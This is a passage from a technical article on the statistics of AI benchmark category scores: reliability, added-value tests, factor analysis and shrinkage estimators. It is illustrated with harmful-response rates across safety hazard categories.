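Solving for k shows that a reliability of .80 among the frontier models would require about 14 times as many items, or 710 in a single category.

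The table below adds the results of Haberman's test for a suite of ten such categories, assuming all have the same spread and every pair has the same true correlation.

| Standard deviation of true scores across models (points) | Reliability with 50 items | Items for a reliability of .80 | The category score beats the total if the true correlation between categories is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | .88 | 28 | .88 |
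| 7 | .60 | 130 | .63 |
| 3 | .22 | 710 | .34 |

A 50-item category score adds value when the models differ widely, unless the categories are nearly interchangeable. If the models are similar, the total score is a better guide to a model's ability in the category, even when the categories are only moderately correlated. A category score that adds value can still be unreliable. With a spread of 3 points among models and a correlation of .2 between categories, the category score is a better guide than the total, but 78% of its variance is noise.

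These figures don't account for the noise that cancels when all models answer the same items. If half of the noise variance cancels, the frontier reliability rises from .22 to .36, and reaching the target of .80 takes about 360 items.

Older benchmarks also lose reliability as models improve. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that the spread in scores among models released at about the same time shrinks toward zero as the scores approach the maximum. A hard exam can have a similar problem. Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026), in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, analysed results from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions in eight subject areas. Although models got only 17% of the analysed items right on average, the exam measured models of middling ability most precisely and the strongest models much less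 precisely.

To run Haberman's test, the developer in the running example would need other models' results on the same prompts. If those models had a spread of 5 points, each 20-prompt category would have a reliability of .36, and a category score would predict the true rate in that category better than the total score only if the true rates correlated below about .42.

### One general factor or several

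*Factor analysis* can help show how distinct the categories of an AI suite are. It looks for a small number of underlying variables, or factors, that explain why scores rise and fall together. If one factor explains nearly everything, a model that is good in one category is good in all of them. Researchers usually analyze one average score per benchmark or category rather than individual items. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, explains that a statistical model of individual items needs at least one parameter per item, and there are too few language models to estimate them all.

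Several recent analyses found that a single factor explained most of the variance in model scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that this factor explained 75% of the variance for 156 models on ten benchmarks. In *AGC-Bench* (2026), a creativity suite, it explained 81.5% of the variance for 83 models across six domains. The second result is more relevant here because the domains belong to a single suite.

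Category scores can add information even when the first factor explains this much of the variance. In the ten-category example above, a true correlation of .8 between categories would produce a first factor with 82% of the true variance. The squared true correlation between a category and the total would also be .82, so the PRMSE of the total couldn't exceed .82. A category score with a reliability of .88 would therefore still add something to the total score. A dominant factor raises the reliability that a category score needs, and small categories often can't reach it.

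Sharma and colleagues looked for subject-specific abilities within HLE. They gave 513 of its multiple-choice questions to 37 models and kept 29 models and 428 questions for the analysis. If the eight subjects measured different abilities, questions from the same subject should have similar patterns of which models get them right. Subject labels explained only 3.5% of the variance in the main patterns. In simulated data where every model had a single ability, the labels explained 3.1% on average by chance, and the threshold for evidence of separate abilities was 4.2%.

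With only 29 models, this negative result could reflect a weak test. The researchers therefore also simulated models with separate abilities, and found that their analyses would have detected clearly distinct ones. The analyses could have missed small differences, and the models' rankings varied between subjects slightly more than a single ability would predict. The researchers conclude that the subject scores in this subset don't justify claims about separate capabilities. Only four of the eight subjects had 50 or more items, so scores for the other four would be unreliable even if the abilities were distinct.

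*From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents the strongest case for several factors. It reports eight in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks, and two models with nearly equal ratings from human users (1322 and 1316) have quite different profiles across the eight. The number of factors depends on the rule for how many to keep. The paper used the Kaiser rule, which keeps any factor that explains more variance than a single task does, together with a target of 85% of the variance. A stricter method, *parallel analysis*, keeps only factors that explain more variance than the corresponding factor in random data of the same size. It found one factor in the study of 156 models and up to three in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), where the first explained almost 70% of the variance.

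Even if there are eight factors, they might not match a suite's categories. Maimon and colleagues found that two question-answering benchmarks belonged to different factors, while a test of paraphrases in news text and a test of legal contracts belonged to the same one. A suite's categories could therefore summarize the differences between models poorly.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, applied two tests to the same leaderboard. Parallel analysis of 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks kept one factor. Zhu then predicted each of four benchmarks of professional and agentic work from the other eleven. The average of the other scores explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement was larger than chance would explain, but it appeared only with linear prediction methods. With tree-based methods, the average predicted better than the three factors.

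There seems to be a little information beyond a single index. The result is weak evidence about small categories, since whole benchmarks tend to have many more items. Zhu also did not test whether a benchmark's own score adds anything to the total.

Part of the general factor may be progress over time. Newer models are better at nearly everything, so scores on all benchmarks rise together in a table that covers several years. When Zhu removed the part of each score that release date could predict, the first factor's share of the benchmarks' shared variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for that drop runs from −5 to 33 points, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. According to Zhu, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) made a similar adjustment for model scale, and the average correlation between benchmarks fell from .64 to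 .48.

Krakauer found that the average correlation between four benchmarks was .90 among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but .43 among four models from late 2024 and 2025. He warns that four models are too few to confirm a change. If the drop is real, limiting a table to recent models makes the categories more distinct but their scores less reliable, and these changes have opposite effects on Haberman's test. An evaluator can't tell in advance which effect is larger, so they have to run the test on the models they want to compare.

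### Related models are not independent test-takers

A table of models can contain far fewer independent cases than rows. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) examined 21 models with the same architecture, but only six were trained from scratch, and the other 15 were fine-tuned versions of those six. Krakauer adds that even models from different companies learn from overlapping data, and that developers work to improve on the same known benchmarks. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) avoided factor analysis on the grounds that language models don't meet its assumptions.

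Suppose a table has 30 models, and 10 of them are fine-tuned versions of one base model that refuses most medical questions. All 10 score low in medicine and normally elsewhere. The medical score then looks reliable and distinct from the total score, but the result comes from one company's training decision and may not hold for any other model.

The result also depends on what counts as a separate model. The leaderboard that Zhu studied lists the same model several times under different reasoning settings. With one row per model, the first factor's share of the common variance rose from 74.5% to 90.2%.

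Having so few models would be a problem even if they were all independent. With ten frontier models and a true reliability of .22, the estimate of the variance between models is so uncertain that a 95% interval for the reliability runs from 0 to about .77. The real uncertainty is larger because some models are related.

An evaluator can reduce these problems by keeping one row per base model and repeating Haberman's test with each model family left out in turn. If the result changes when one family is missing, it isn't a general property of the suite. Leaving out models at random is a weaker check. In *AGC-Bench*, the general factor stayed stable across 500 random draws of 60 of the 83 models, but each draw would have had roughly the same mix of families.

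### What to do when a category score fails

Adding items is the best remedy if the category matters and its true scores differ from the total. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a hazard category with 20 prompts and a reliability of .36 would need about 144 prompts in total to reach .80, provided that the new prompts are as varied as the old. Adding items won't help if the category measures the same thing as the rest of the suite, because each new item then improves the total as well.

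The developer could raise reliability without writing new prompts by merging the twelve hazards into three groups of four, with 80 prompts each. If the four true rates in a group are perfectly correlated across models, reliability rises from .36 to .69. If their correlation is only .5, it rises to .58, because some of the real differences between models cancel in the average. Merging also hides any differences within a group, which is a serious drawback when one of the four hazards is much more severe than the others.

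Another choice is to stop reporting the category score. Sinharay and colleagues describe an exam of computer and information skills that an expert committee had divided into seven areas. Factor analysis found only one factor, so the exam reports a single overall score. To give readers some detail without separate scores, they suggest showing examples of items that people at each score level can usually answer. They don't think a score should be kept just because users find it helpful, since an unreliable score will be right about some examinees and wrong about many others. But Brennan would allow a category score that fails the comparison with the total if it is reliable enough by itself, because the total also reflects abilities unrelated to the category.

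The evaluator can also keep the category and adjust its score. Brennan discusses using the total alone, rescaled to look like a category score, but warns that examinees would then have the same ranking in every category treated this way. Sinharay and colleagues instead recommend considering a weighted average of the category score and the total, which keeps some of the category's own information.

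## Adjusting category scores with results from many models

When a table has many models' scores in each category, the reliability of each category and the correlations between categories determine how far to adjust a raw score and toward what value.

### Moving a score toward the group average

The simplest adjustment uses only the category's own results:

adjusted score = group average + reliability × (raw score − group average)

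Gardner (2022), in *Evaluating When Subscores Can Have Value in Psychological and Health Applications*, credits this formula to a 1923 work by Truman Kelley. The reliability is the *shrinkage weight*, the fraction of the adjusted score that comes from the raw score. If the reliability is 1, the score doesn't change, and if it is 0, every model gets the group average.

The weight follows from ordinary regression. The best straight-line prediction of true scores from raw scores has a slope of Cov(raw, true) / Var(raw), which is the reliability. For the examinee with 12 points in mathematics on the teachers' exam, the calculation is

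19.4 + .85 × (12 − 19.4) = 13.1

Suppose the developer in the running example obtains other models' results on the same 240 prompts. These models average 10% in every category, and their true rates have a standard deviation of 5 points. The reliability of a 20-prompt category is then .36, so the score of 25% becomes 10 + .36 × 15, or 15.4%.

Adjusting scores with Kelley's formula multiplies their mean squared error by the reliability. In this example, the typical error falls from 6.7 points for the raw scores to 4.0 for the adjusted scores. Giving every model the same score of 10% would have a typical error of 5 points, which is still more accurate than the raw scores. This happens whenever the reliability is below .5.

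The formula doesn't change the order of the models within a category, because every score moves by the same fraction of its distance from the average. It can change the order of one model's categories if they have different averages or reliabilities.

The adjusted score depends on which models are in the comparison group. Suppose a model gives one harmful response in 20 (5%), and the models in the table average 40% with a true standard deviation of 15 points. The reliability is about .67, and the adjusted rate is 16%. If the evaluator keeps only cautious models that average 5%, the adjusted rate stays at 5%. The 16% estimate is reasonable if the evaluator knows nothing about the model except that it is in the table. A developer who has trained the model heavily to refuse knows more, and should compare it with models trained in a similar way.

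The formula also cannot correct an error that all the models share, such as the effect of unusually easy prompts, because the group average contains the same error.

### Adding the total score

Kelley's formula ignores the other 220 responses. The estimate from the total score alone, which Haberman compares with it in his added-value test, is

adjusted score = category average + c × (total score − average total)

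The constant c is the covariance between the true category score and the true total, divided by the variance of the observed total. In the mathematics example c is .31, so the examinee's estimate is 19.4 + .31 × (75 − 78.6), or 18.3. Everyone with a total of 75 gets this same estimate, regardless of how they did in mathematics.

Haberman's weighted average uses both scores:

adjusted score = category average + a × (category score − category average) + b × (total score − average total)

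With s for the category score and x for the total, the two weights are the solution of

a × Var(s) + b × Cov(s, x) = Var(s_true)

a × Cov(s, x) + b × Var(x) = Cov(s_true, x_true)

An evaluator can estimate every quantity in these equations from the same variances, covariances and reliabilities that Haberman's added-value test needs. For mathematics, Sinharay and colleagues give a = .62 and b = .11, so the examinee's estimate is

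19.4 + .62 × (12 − 19.4) + .11 × (75 − 78.6) = 14.4

The weighted average gives a higher estimate than the 13.1 from Kelley's formula, even though her total is below average. The total includes the mathematics score, so each mathematics point has a combined weight of .62 + .11 = .73, and each point in another subject has a weight of .11. Her mathematics score was 7.4 points below average, and the weighted average multiplies that difference by .73 instead of the .85 in Kelley's formula. Her other three scores together were 3.8 points above average, which also raises the estimate a little.

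### Giving each category its own weight

The weighted average treats all the other categories alike. If fraud scores correlate closely with cybercrime scores but hardly at all with self-harm scores, an evaluator would want the cybercrime score to count for more when estimating the true fraud score. *Augmented Scores* (Wainer, Vevea and colleagues, 2001) describes a method that allows this, called *augmentation*, which estimates each true category score from all the category scores together. Using data from outside a category in this way is called *borrowing strength*.

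With the scores of one model written as a list, the formula is

adjusted scores = averages + T × O⁻¹ × (raw scores − averages)

O is the matrix of variances and covariances of the observed category scores across models, and T is the same matrix for the true scores. With a single category, T × O⁻¹ is the true variance divided by the observed variance, so the formula reduces to Kelley's.

*Estimating true subscores using Wainer's augmentation method*, a function in an R package, does this with little computation. It calculates the covariance matrix O directly from the table of scores. It then makes a copy of O and multiplies each category's variance, on the diagonal, by that category's reliability. The covariances off the diagonal stay the same, as in Haberman's test.

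For the reliabilities, the function uses *coefficient alpha*. For a category of k items,

alpha = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the category's point total)

Alpha compares the variance of the point total across models with the variances of the individual items. If models that do well on one item tend to do well on the others, the total varies much more than it would if the items were unrelated, and alpha is high. Calculating alpha requires results for every item, which many published tables leave out. Alpha also assumes that errors on different items are unrelated. Near-duplicate prompts break this assumption and push alpha up, so the method gives too much weight to the category's own score.

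The covariances can be misleading too. Suppose a language-model grader is lenient toward a few models in every category because of their writing style. Those models' scores all shift in the same direction, and the shared grading error is counted as a real similarity between the categories. Augmentation then makes the error larger, because it uses each lenient grade as evidence about the other categories.

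### A worked case with two categories

Suppose a suite has a weak category with a reliability of .5 and a strong one with a reliability of .9, and the true scores correlate .8 across models. It is convenient to measure each score from the group average, in units of the standard deviation of the true scores. Each true variance is then 1, and the observed variances are 1/.5 = 2 and 1/.9 = 1.11. For the weak category, the matrix formula gives

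weight on its own score = (1.11 − .8²) / (2 × 1.11 − .8²) = .30

weight on the other score = .8 × (2 − 1) / (2 × 1.11 − .8²) = .51

The other category's score gets more weight (.51) than the category's own (.30). In these units, the PRMSE is the weight on the category's own score plus the correlation times the weight on the other score, or .30 + .8 × .51 = .70. Kelley's formula would give a PRMSE of only .50.

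If a model scores 2 below average in the weak category and 1 above average in the strong one, its estimate in the weak category is .30 × (−2) + .51 × 1, or about −0.1. A score that looked very poor becomes almost exactly average. The table shows how much this adjustment depends on the correlation.

| True correlation | Weight on own score | Weight on other score | PRMSE | Estimate for the model at −2 and +1 |
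|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .50 | 0 | .50 | −1.0 |
| .5 | .44 | .25 | .56 | −0.6 |
| .8 | .30 | .51 | .70 | −0.1 |

The strong category gains almost nothing in return. At a correlation of .8, its PRMSE rises from .900 to .904, and the model's estimate for that category is 0.75, compared with 0.9 from Kelley's formula. The gap between the model's two scores shrinks from 3 to about 0.8.

This is the best linear estimate for a model with these two scores if it resembles the others in the table. A model with a real, specific weakness could have the same scores, and the adjustment would then remove most of the evidence of that weakness.

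### The running example with twelve categories

When all categories have the same reliability, the same spread and the same correlation with one another, augmentation and Haberman's weighted average give the same result. It has a simple form. One shrinkage weight applies to the model's average over all categories, and a smaller one applies to the amount by which a category differs from that average. The second weight is

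(1 − correlation) × true variance / ((1 − correlation) × true variance + noise variance)

The developer's model has the same overall rate as the other models (10%), so only this second weight matters. The high category is 15 points above the model's average. The true variance is 25 and the noise variance is 45.

| True correlation between categories | Weight on the 15-point difference | Adjusted rate | PRMSE |
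|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .36 | 15.4% | .36 |
| .3 | .28 | 14.2% | .43 |
| .6 | .18 | 12.7% | .58 |
| .8 | .10 | 11.5% | .71 |

The gain in accuracy is largest when the categories are most alike, but at a correlation of .8 the total score alone would reach a PRMSE of .69. The adjusted category score then mostly reflects the total score. A high PRMSE therefore doesn't show that an adjusted score contains much information specific to its category, and evaluators should report the total score's PRMSE alongside it.

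### How many models the estimates need

In *Methods for Examining the Psychometric Quality of Subscores*, Wedman and Lyrén (2015) used results from four sittings of a college admission test, each with more than 40,000 people. They drew repeated samples to find how many test takers were needed to reach the same decision as with the full data at least 95% of the time. Haberman's added-value test required 1,200 test takers, and deciding whether augmented scores were clearly better than raw ones required 1,600.

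AI evaluators are more likely to have 30 or 60 models than 1,600. The figures don't set a minimum for useful adjustment, since a tiny difference can flip the decision when two estimates are about equally good. But with so few models, the weights are also uncertain. In the two-category case, a true correlation of .8 appears as an observed correlation of .54. Even if the evaluator knew both reliabilities exactly, a typical 95% interval for the true correlation would run from about .33 to above 1 with 30 independent models, compared with .75 to .85 with 1,600.

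Overestimating the correlation is riskier than underestimating it. If the true correlation is .8 and the evaluator uses the weights for .5, the PRMSE in the weak category falls from .70 to .65, still well above the .50 from Kelley's formula. If the true correlation is .5 and the evaluator uses the weights for .8, the PRMSE is .49, slightly worse than ignoring the other category. When the table is small, it is safer to assume a correlation at the lower end of the plausible range.

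Augmentation also needs more models when there are more categories. It estimates a separate covariance for each pair of categories, which means 66 for twelve categories and 946 for the 44 in SORRY-Bench. The matrix O has no inverse unless there are more models than categories, so twelve categories need at least 13 models. With only slightly more than that, the inverse exists but mostly reflects chance.

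Haberman's weighted average needs only two weights per category, and on exams it loses almost no accuracy. The table below shows Sinharay and colleagues' PRMSE values for the teachers' exam.

| Category (30 items each) | Own score, Kelley's formula | Total alone | Weighted average | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language arts and reading | .71 | .72 | .80 | .80 |
| Mathematics | .85 | .76 | .87 | .87 |
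| Social studies | .67 | .74 | .79 | .80 |
| Science | .72 | .79 | .83 | .83 |

By the Spearman-Brown formula, raising the science score's reliability from .72 to .83 by adding items would take 27 more, almost doubling the category. Mathematics gains much less from the adjustment because its own score is already fairly reliable. For a table with a few dozen models, the weighted average seems the better choice unless there is strong reason to expect some categories to correlate more than others.

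### How much strength an evaluator can borrow

Edwards and Vevea (2006) addressed this question with simulated tests in *An Empirical Bayes Approach to Subscore Augmentation*. In an *empirical Bayes* method, the data determine how strongly scores are shrunk. Edwards and Vevea varied the number of categories, their length and the correlations between them. They judged the scores by typical error, reliability, the percentage of examinees placed in the correct proficiency range, and the percentage whose adjusted score was closer to the truth than the unadjusted one.

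The last two measures are useful for AI evaluations because an average improvement can hide many individual losses. In the two-category case with a correlation of .8, and assuming normal distributions, the augmented score is closer to the truth than the raw score for about 71% of models and farther from it for the other 29%. Placement in the correct range corresponds to checking a model against a limit, such as the developer's 20%.

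In a related thesis that Edwards supervised, Gardner simulated 250 people's answers to psychological questionnaires with two or five subscales of four or eight items each. The four-item subscales had an average reliability of .74, the same as a 100-prompt hazard category when models' true rates average 10% with a standard deviation of 5 points. The table shows the typical error in points for these subscales.

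| Estimate | True correlation .3 | True correlation .7 | True correlation .9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 1.90 | 1.89 | 1.90 |
| Kelley's formula | 1.64 | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| Total score alone | 2.41 | 1.78 | 1.34 |
| Weighted average | 1.61 | 1.48 | 1.29 |

The weighted average reduced the error by 15% at the lowest correlation and by 32% at the highest. With eight items per subscale and a reliability of .85, the reductions were 9% and 25%. At a correlation of .3, nearly all of the improvement came from Kelley's formula, and the total alone was less accurate than the raw score. Replacing category scores with the total can therefore increase the error if the categories are distinct. The weighted average reduces this risk by giving the total less weight in that case.

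These results come from 250 respondents, so the weights were fairly accurate. The estimated true correlations had typical errors between .02 and .08. Sampling error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so with 50 models these errors would be more than twice as large.

On real exams, too, Sinharay found that augmented scores had added value more often than raw ones. Wedman and Lyrén counted an augmented score as clearly better only if its PRMSE closed at least 10% of the gap to 1 left by the category score, and at least 10% of the gap left by the total score. All five subtests on the older version of the admission test met this standard, as did five of the eight on the newer version. The newer version's two main sections, with 80 items each and reliabilities around .9, gained nothing from augmentation.

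Reading comprehension was one subtest that failed. In one sitting, its 20 items had a reliability of .63, the total score had a PRMSE of .81 for the same skill, and the augmented subscore reached .82. Comparing only .63 with .82 would suggest a large improvement from augmentation, but the total score accounts for almost all of it. In *Book Review*, Edwards (2025) discusses a guide to subscores by Haberman and three colleagues and describes augmentation as fixing poor reliability by giving up some specificity.

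The gain needed to justify an adjusted score also depends on how the score will be used. Sinharay and colleagues suggest that even a gain of .01 may be enough for a licensing decision, while a report on an examinee's strengths and weaknesses may require a larger one.

### Multidimensional item response models

The methods so far use one average per category. *Item response theory* instead models each answer. In a common version, the chance that a test taker gets an item right is

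1 / (1 + exp(−a × (ability − b)))

Here b is the item's difficulty and a measures how sharply the item separates stronger from weaker test takers. A *multidimensional* model gives each test taker several abilities, for example one per category, and estimates how these abilities correlate. Answers in one category then inform the estimates in another through these correlations, much as they do in augmentation. The item response model also gives more weight to items that separate test takers well.

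Studies disagree on whether this extra detail improves the scores much. Sinharay and colleagues cite two comparisons that found multidimensional models and augmentation to be the most accurate methods overall, and two others that found little difference between them. In 22 of the 26 subtest results on which Wedman and Lyrén could compare the methods, the multidimensional model had the higher PRMSE, by up to .05. In one sitting, however, augmentation was ahead by .03 on sentence completion and .05 on English reading.

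Some of the model's advantage came from how it treats items rather than from borrowing information across subtests. When Wedman and Lyrén fitted a separate one-dimensional model to each subtest, with no borrowing, the PRMSE was already slightly higher than the raw score's reliability in most cases.

The small gain comes with a much larger estimation problem. Wedman and Lyrén cite a recommendation of about 1,000 test takers for stable results. They had far more, but their computers could not complete the five-ability analysis on the full data for the older test, so they used random samples of up to 7,000 people. For SORRY-Bench's 440 base prompts, a statistical model with two parameters per item would require estimating 880 item parameters and 946 correlations between categories from the results of 56 language models. Fitting it would require strong assumptions about how the items resemble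 one another. Haberman's weighted average would need 88 weights for the same table.

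## Adjusting the category scores of a single model

A developer with results for only one model can still use the model's other categories to judge each category's score. If most of the model's harmful-response rates are close to 9%, a category at 25% is probably that high partly by chance. If the rates range from 0% to 60%, there is less reason to doubt the 25%.

### The shrinkage weight

Suppose the model's true category scores vary around its average with variance A, the *between-category variance*. Noise adds a further variance V, the *sampling variance*, to each raw score. The adjusted score has the same form as in Kelley's formula, with the model's average as the value to shrink toward:

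adjusted score = average + w × (raw score − average)

where w is the shrinkage weight. This score can be wrong for two reasons. It keeps a fraction w of the noise, and it loses a fraction 1 − w of the category's real difference from the average. Its mean squared error is therefore

w² × V + (1 − w)² × A

A larger weight lets in more noise but preserves more of the real difference. The error is smallest where the two effects balance, at w × V = (1 − w) × A, which gives

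w = A / (A + V)

This is the formula for reliability, except that it uses the spread among one model's categories instead of the spread among models. Shrinkage again multiplies the mean squared error by the weight, so to halve that error, half of each adjusted score must come from the model's average.

In the running example, the average is 10% and each category has 20 prompts, so the sampling variance is 0.10 × 0.90 / 20 = .0045. If the true rates have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, the between-category variance is .0016, and

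w = .0016 / (.0016 + .0045) = .26

The raw 25% becomes 10 + .26 × 15, or 13.9%. The table shows how much this result depends on the spread of the true rates. Its last column assumes that the developer knows the average and the between-category variance.

| Standard deviation of the true category rates (points) | Shrinkage weight | A raw 25% becomes | Typical error, against 6.7 points for raw scores |
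|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | .08 | 11.2% | 1.9 |
| 4 | .26 | 13.9% | 3.4 |
| 7 | .52 | 17.8% | 4.8 |
| 10 | .69 | 20.3% | 5.6 |

The adjusted score exceeds the developer's 20% limit only if the true rates have a standard deviation of more than about 9.5 points.

### Estimating the between-category variance

The raw scores vary because the true scores differ and because of noise, so their variance is roughly A + V. Subtracting the sampling variance leaves an estimate of A:

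between-category variance ≈ variance of the raw scores − sampling variance

Suppose the twelve categories have 5, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0 harmful responses. The variance of the raw scores is .0059, and subtracting .0045 leaves .0014. That is a standard deviation of 3.8 points, close to the 4 points assumed above.

Twelve categories are too few to estimate the spread of the true rates precisely. Even if every true rate were 10%, chance would produce at least this much variation about one time in five. A rough 95% interval for the standard deviation of the true rates runs from 0 to 11 points. The weight could then be anything from 0 to .74, so the data barely determine how far to shrink the score. The adjusted score, 13.9% here, could be anywhere from 10% to 21%.

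The subtraction can also give a negative estimate of the between-category variance. The usual remedy is to set the estimate to zero, which makes every category's adjusted score equal to the model's average. *Shrinkage Estimators in Online Experiments* (2019) applies the same limit so that scores don't "shrink past the mean". If the true standard deviation between categories is 4 points, twelve categories of 20 prompts each will produce a zero or negative estimate about 30% of the time. A table of twelve identical adjusted scores is therefore weak evidence that the true rates are equal.

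### The James-Stein result

The derivation of the weight assumes that the true category scores are draws from one distribution. The statistician Charles Stein proved that shrinkage can reduce the total error even for unrelated quantities, so an evaluator may have reason to let the fraud rate affect the self-harm estimate even if the two problems are separate. In 1961, Stein and Willard James published a simple formula for this kind of shrinkage.

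Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, explain the result for independent scores whose noise is normal and has the same known variance. Shrinking three or more such scores toward any values chosen in advance lowers their expected total squared error, whatever the true scores are. Shrinking them toward their own average requires at least four scores. For k categories, the weight is

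w = 1 − (k − 3) × V / S

where S is the sum of the squared differences between the raw scores and their average. In the example S is .065, so the weight is 1 − 9 × .0045 / .065, or .38.

The subtraction method described earlier gives the same formula with k − 1 in place of k − 3. *Mixed Models and Shrinkage Estimation for Balanced and Unbalanced Designs* (2021) derives that version from an empirical Bayes model and notes that standard mixed-model software can fit it. With twelve categories, the change lowers the weight from .38 to .24 and the adjusted score from 15.7% to 13.6%, but it would make little difference with a hundred categories.

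Efron and Morris also give an upper limit on the expected total squared error:

V × ( k − (k − 3)² / (k − 3 + D) )

D is the sum of the squared differences between the true scores and their average, divided by V. The raw scores have an expected total of V × k. If the twelve true scores have a standard deviation of 4 points, D is 3.9 and shrinkage lowers the expected total by at least 52%. With a standard deviation of 10 points, it lowers the total by at least 20%. Shrinkage helps less when the true scores differ more, but under these assumptions it never raises the expected total.

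Efron and Morris tested the method on the batting averages of 18 baseball players after 45 attempts each, which resembles a model with 18 categories of 45 items. The weight was .209. They compared the results with each player's average over the rest of the season, on a scale where the noise variance was about 1. Shrinkage reduced the total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01 and improved the estimates for 15 of the 18 players.

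One of the other three was Roberto Clemente, whom they had included because he was an unusually good hitter. His raw average of .400 shrank to .290, and he went on to hit .346. The theorem covers only the total squared error across all the scores. For a single exceptional score, the shrunken score's expected squared error can be several times that of the raw score.

Safety categories also fit the theorem's assumptions less well than batting averages do. The variance of a proportion depends on its true value, so Efron and Morris first transformed each average with an arcsine function that makes the variance nearly constant. The transformed scores had a standard deviation within .036 of 1 for 45 attempts and true averages between .15 and .85. The same transformation gives a standard deviation of about 1.24 for 20 prompts and a true rate of 10%, so it doesn't keep the variance nearly constant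 for small safety categories.

### Categories of different sizes

Categories of different sizes have different sampling variances, so each needs its own weight. Suppose one hazard category has 20 prompts and a raw score of 25%, while another has 100 prompts and a raw score of 20%. If the model's average is 10% and the true rates have a standard deviation of 4 points, the weights are .26 and .64. The adjusted scores are 13.9% for the smaller category and 16.4% for the larger one, so the larger one now ranks as worse.

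Efron and Morris found a reversal like this in infection rates for 36 cities in El Salvador, measured relative to the rate expected for each city's age distribution. The city with the highest raw figure, .293, had a noise standard deviation of .304, and its figure shrank to .035. The next city had a raw figure of .214 and a noise standard deviation of only .039, and its figure shrank to .192, which became the highest.

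Calculating each sampling variance from the category's own score can give too much weight to a score of zero. A category with no harmful responses in 20 would have an estimated variance of zero and a weight of 1, so its score would stay at 0%. The more worrying category, with 5 in 20, would have an estimated variance of .0094 and a weight of only .15, so its score would shrink from 25% to 12.2%. Using the model's overall rate to calculate the sampling variance avoids this problem and moves the 0% to 7.4%.

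The same weight works for the difference between two models in each category. If two versions of a model answer the same 20 prompts, the difference might have a noise standard deviation of 7.9 points, as in the earlier example with a correlation of .3. Suppose the versions are equally safe overall and their true differences have a standard deviation of 4 points across categories. The weight is then .20, and an observed gap of 20 points shrinks to about 4. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (Corani, Benavoli and colleagues, 2016) applies this approach to differences in accuracy between two classifiers across many datasets. It proves that shrinkage still lowers the mean squared error when the repeated test results on each dataset are correlated.

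### The Fay-Herriot model

The model's average is a poor value to shrink toward if the evaluator already has reason to expect a high rate in some categories. The *Fay-Herriot model* replaces it with a prediction for each category. The model dates from 1979, when statisticians used it to estimate incomes in places too small for a census sample to measure well. It has two parts:

raw score = true score + noise, with variance V

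true score = b₀ + b₁ × feature + remainder, with variance A

The feature is anything known about the category that may help predict its score, such as the previous version's harmful-response rate, and a model can include several. A regression across categories estimates b₀ and b₁. The adjusted score is

adjusted score = w × raw score + (1 − w) × predicted score, with w = A / (A + V)

The formula for the weight hasn't changed, but A is now only the variance that the regression doesn't explain. A good feature therefore improves the prediction and makes the adjusted score rely more on that prediction.

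Suppose the previous version's rates predict 18% for the developer's high category, and the remaining differences between categories have a standard deviation of 2 points. The weight on the raw score is then .08, so the raw 25% becomes 18.6%. If the regression had predicted 8%, the adjusted score would be 9.4%. The raw score has little influence in either case, so the accuracy of the adjusted score depends mostly on the accuracy of the regression.

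With twelve categories, the regression can support only one or two features. With more features, it starts to fit the noise in the raw scores, which makes the leftover variance look too small, so the adjusted scores shrink too far.

### Evidence from four small language models

*Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues, 2024) tested a more flexible version of this method on four small open models, including Mistral 7B and Gemma 2B. It used boosted decision trees, which can fit more complicated patterns than a straight-line regression. The features included the text of the questions, the model's confidence in its answers, and which model and task each score came from.

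They estimated the leftover variance by subtraction, as above, but fitted the regression on half of the categories' scores, measured its errors on the other half, and then swapped the halves. Measuring the errors on the same data used to fit the regression would make it look more accurate than it is, and the shrinkage would be too strong.

The researchers drew 1,000 small samples from large question sets and compared the raw scores, regression predictions and adjusted scores from each sample with each model's score on the full set. On multiple-choice questions, the mean squared error of the adjusted scores was on average about 30% lower than that of the raw scores and about 20% lower than that of the regression predictions alone.

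A separate test gave every category the same number of questions. The table shows the median across datasets of each method's mean squared error, divided by that of the raw scores.

| Questions per category | Regression prediction alone | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 1.03 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 1.52 | 0.86 |

The regression's error doesn't shrink as the number of questions per category increases, so with 50 questions it did much worse than the raw scores. The adjusted score avoided this by giving the raw score more weight.

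It didn't always avoid a loss. The next table gives mean squared errors, in thousandths, for tasks where the models had to write an answer.

| Dataset and measure | Raw score | Regression prediction alone | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-bench, exact match | 1.0 | 19.5 | 1.6 |
| SQuAD 2.0, F1 score | 246.0 | 178.0 | 109.5 |
| TriviaQA, exact match | 12.2 | 12.8 | 9.6 |

On BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tasks, the adjusted scores had 60% more error than the raw ones. The raw scores were already precise and the regression predicted poorly, so adjustment could improve them little. If we take the figures of 1.0 and 19.5 as the sampling variance and the leftover variance, the best weight on the raw score is .95, which would lower the error by only 5%. A weight of .77 would produce the observed error of 1.6. When raw scores are precise, misestimating the weight can easily add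 more error than shrinkage could remove.

Fogliato and colleagues mostly analysed the four models together, but analysing each one separately reduced the benefit only slightly. They also removed groups of features one at a time and found that those describing the questions and tasks mattered little. The predictions differed between models but were similar across tasks for the same model, so in practice the method shrank each model's category scores toward something close to that model's own average.

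The 95% intervals for the adjusted scores were about 20% narrower than those for the raw scores and mostly contained the true score at least 90% of the time. Their coverage guarantee holds on average across all categories, so the interval for a particular category may be less reliable.

### Prediction-powered smoothing

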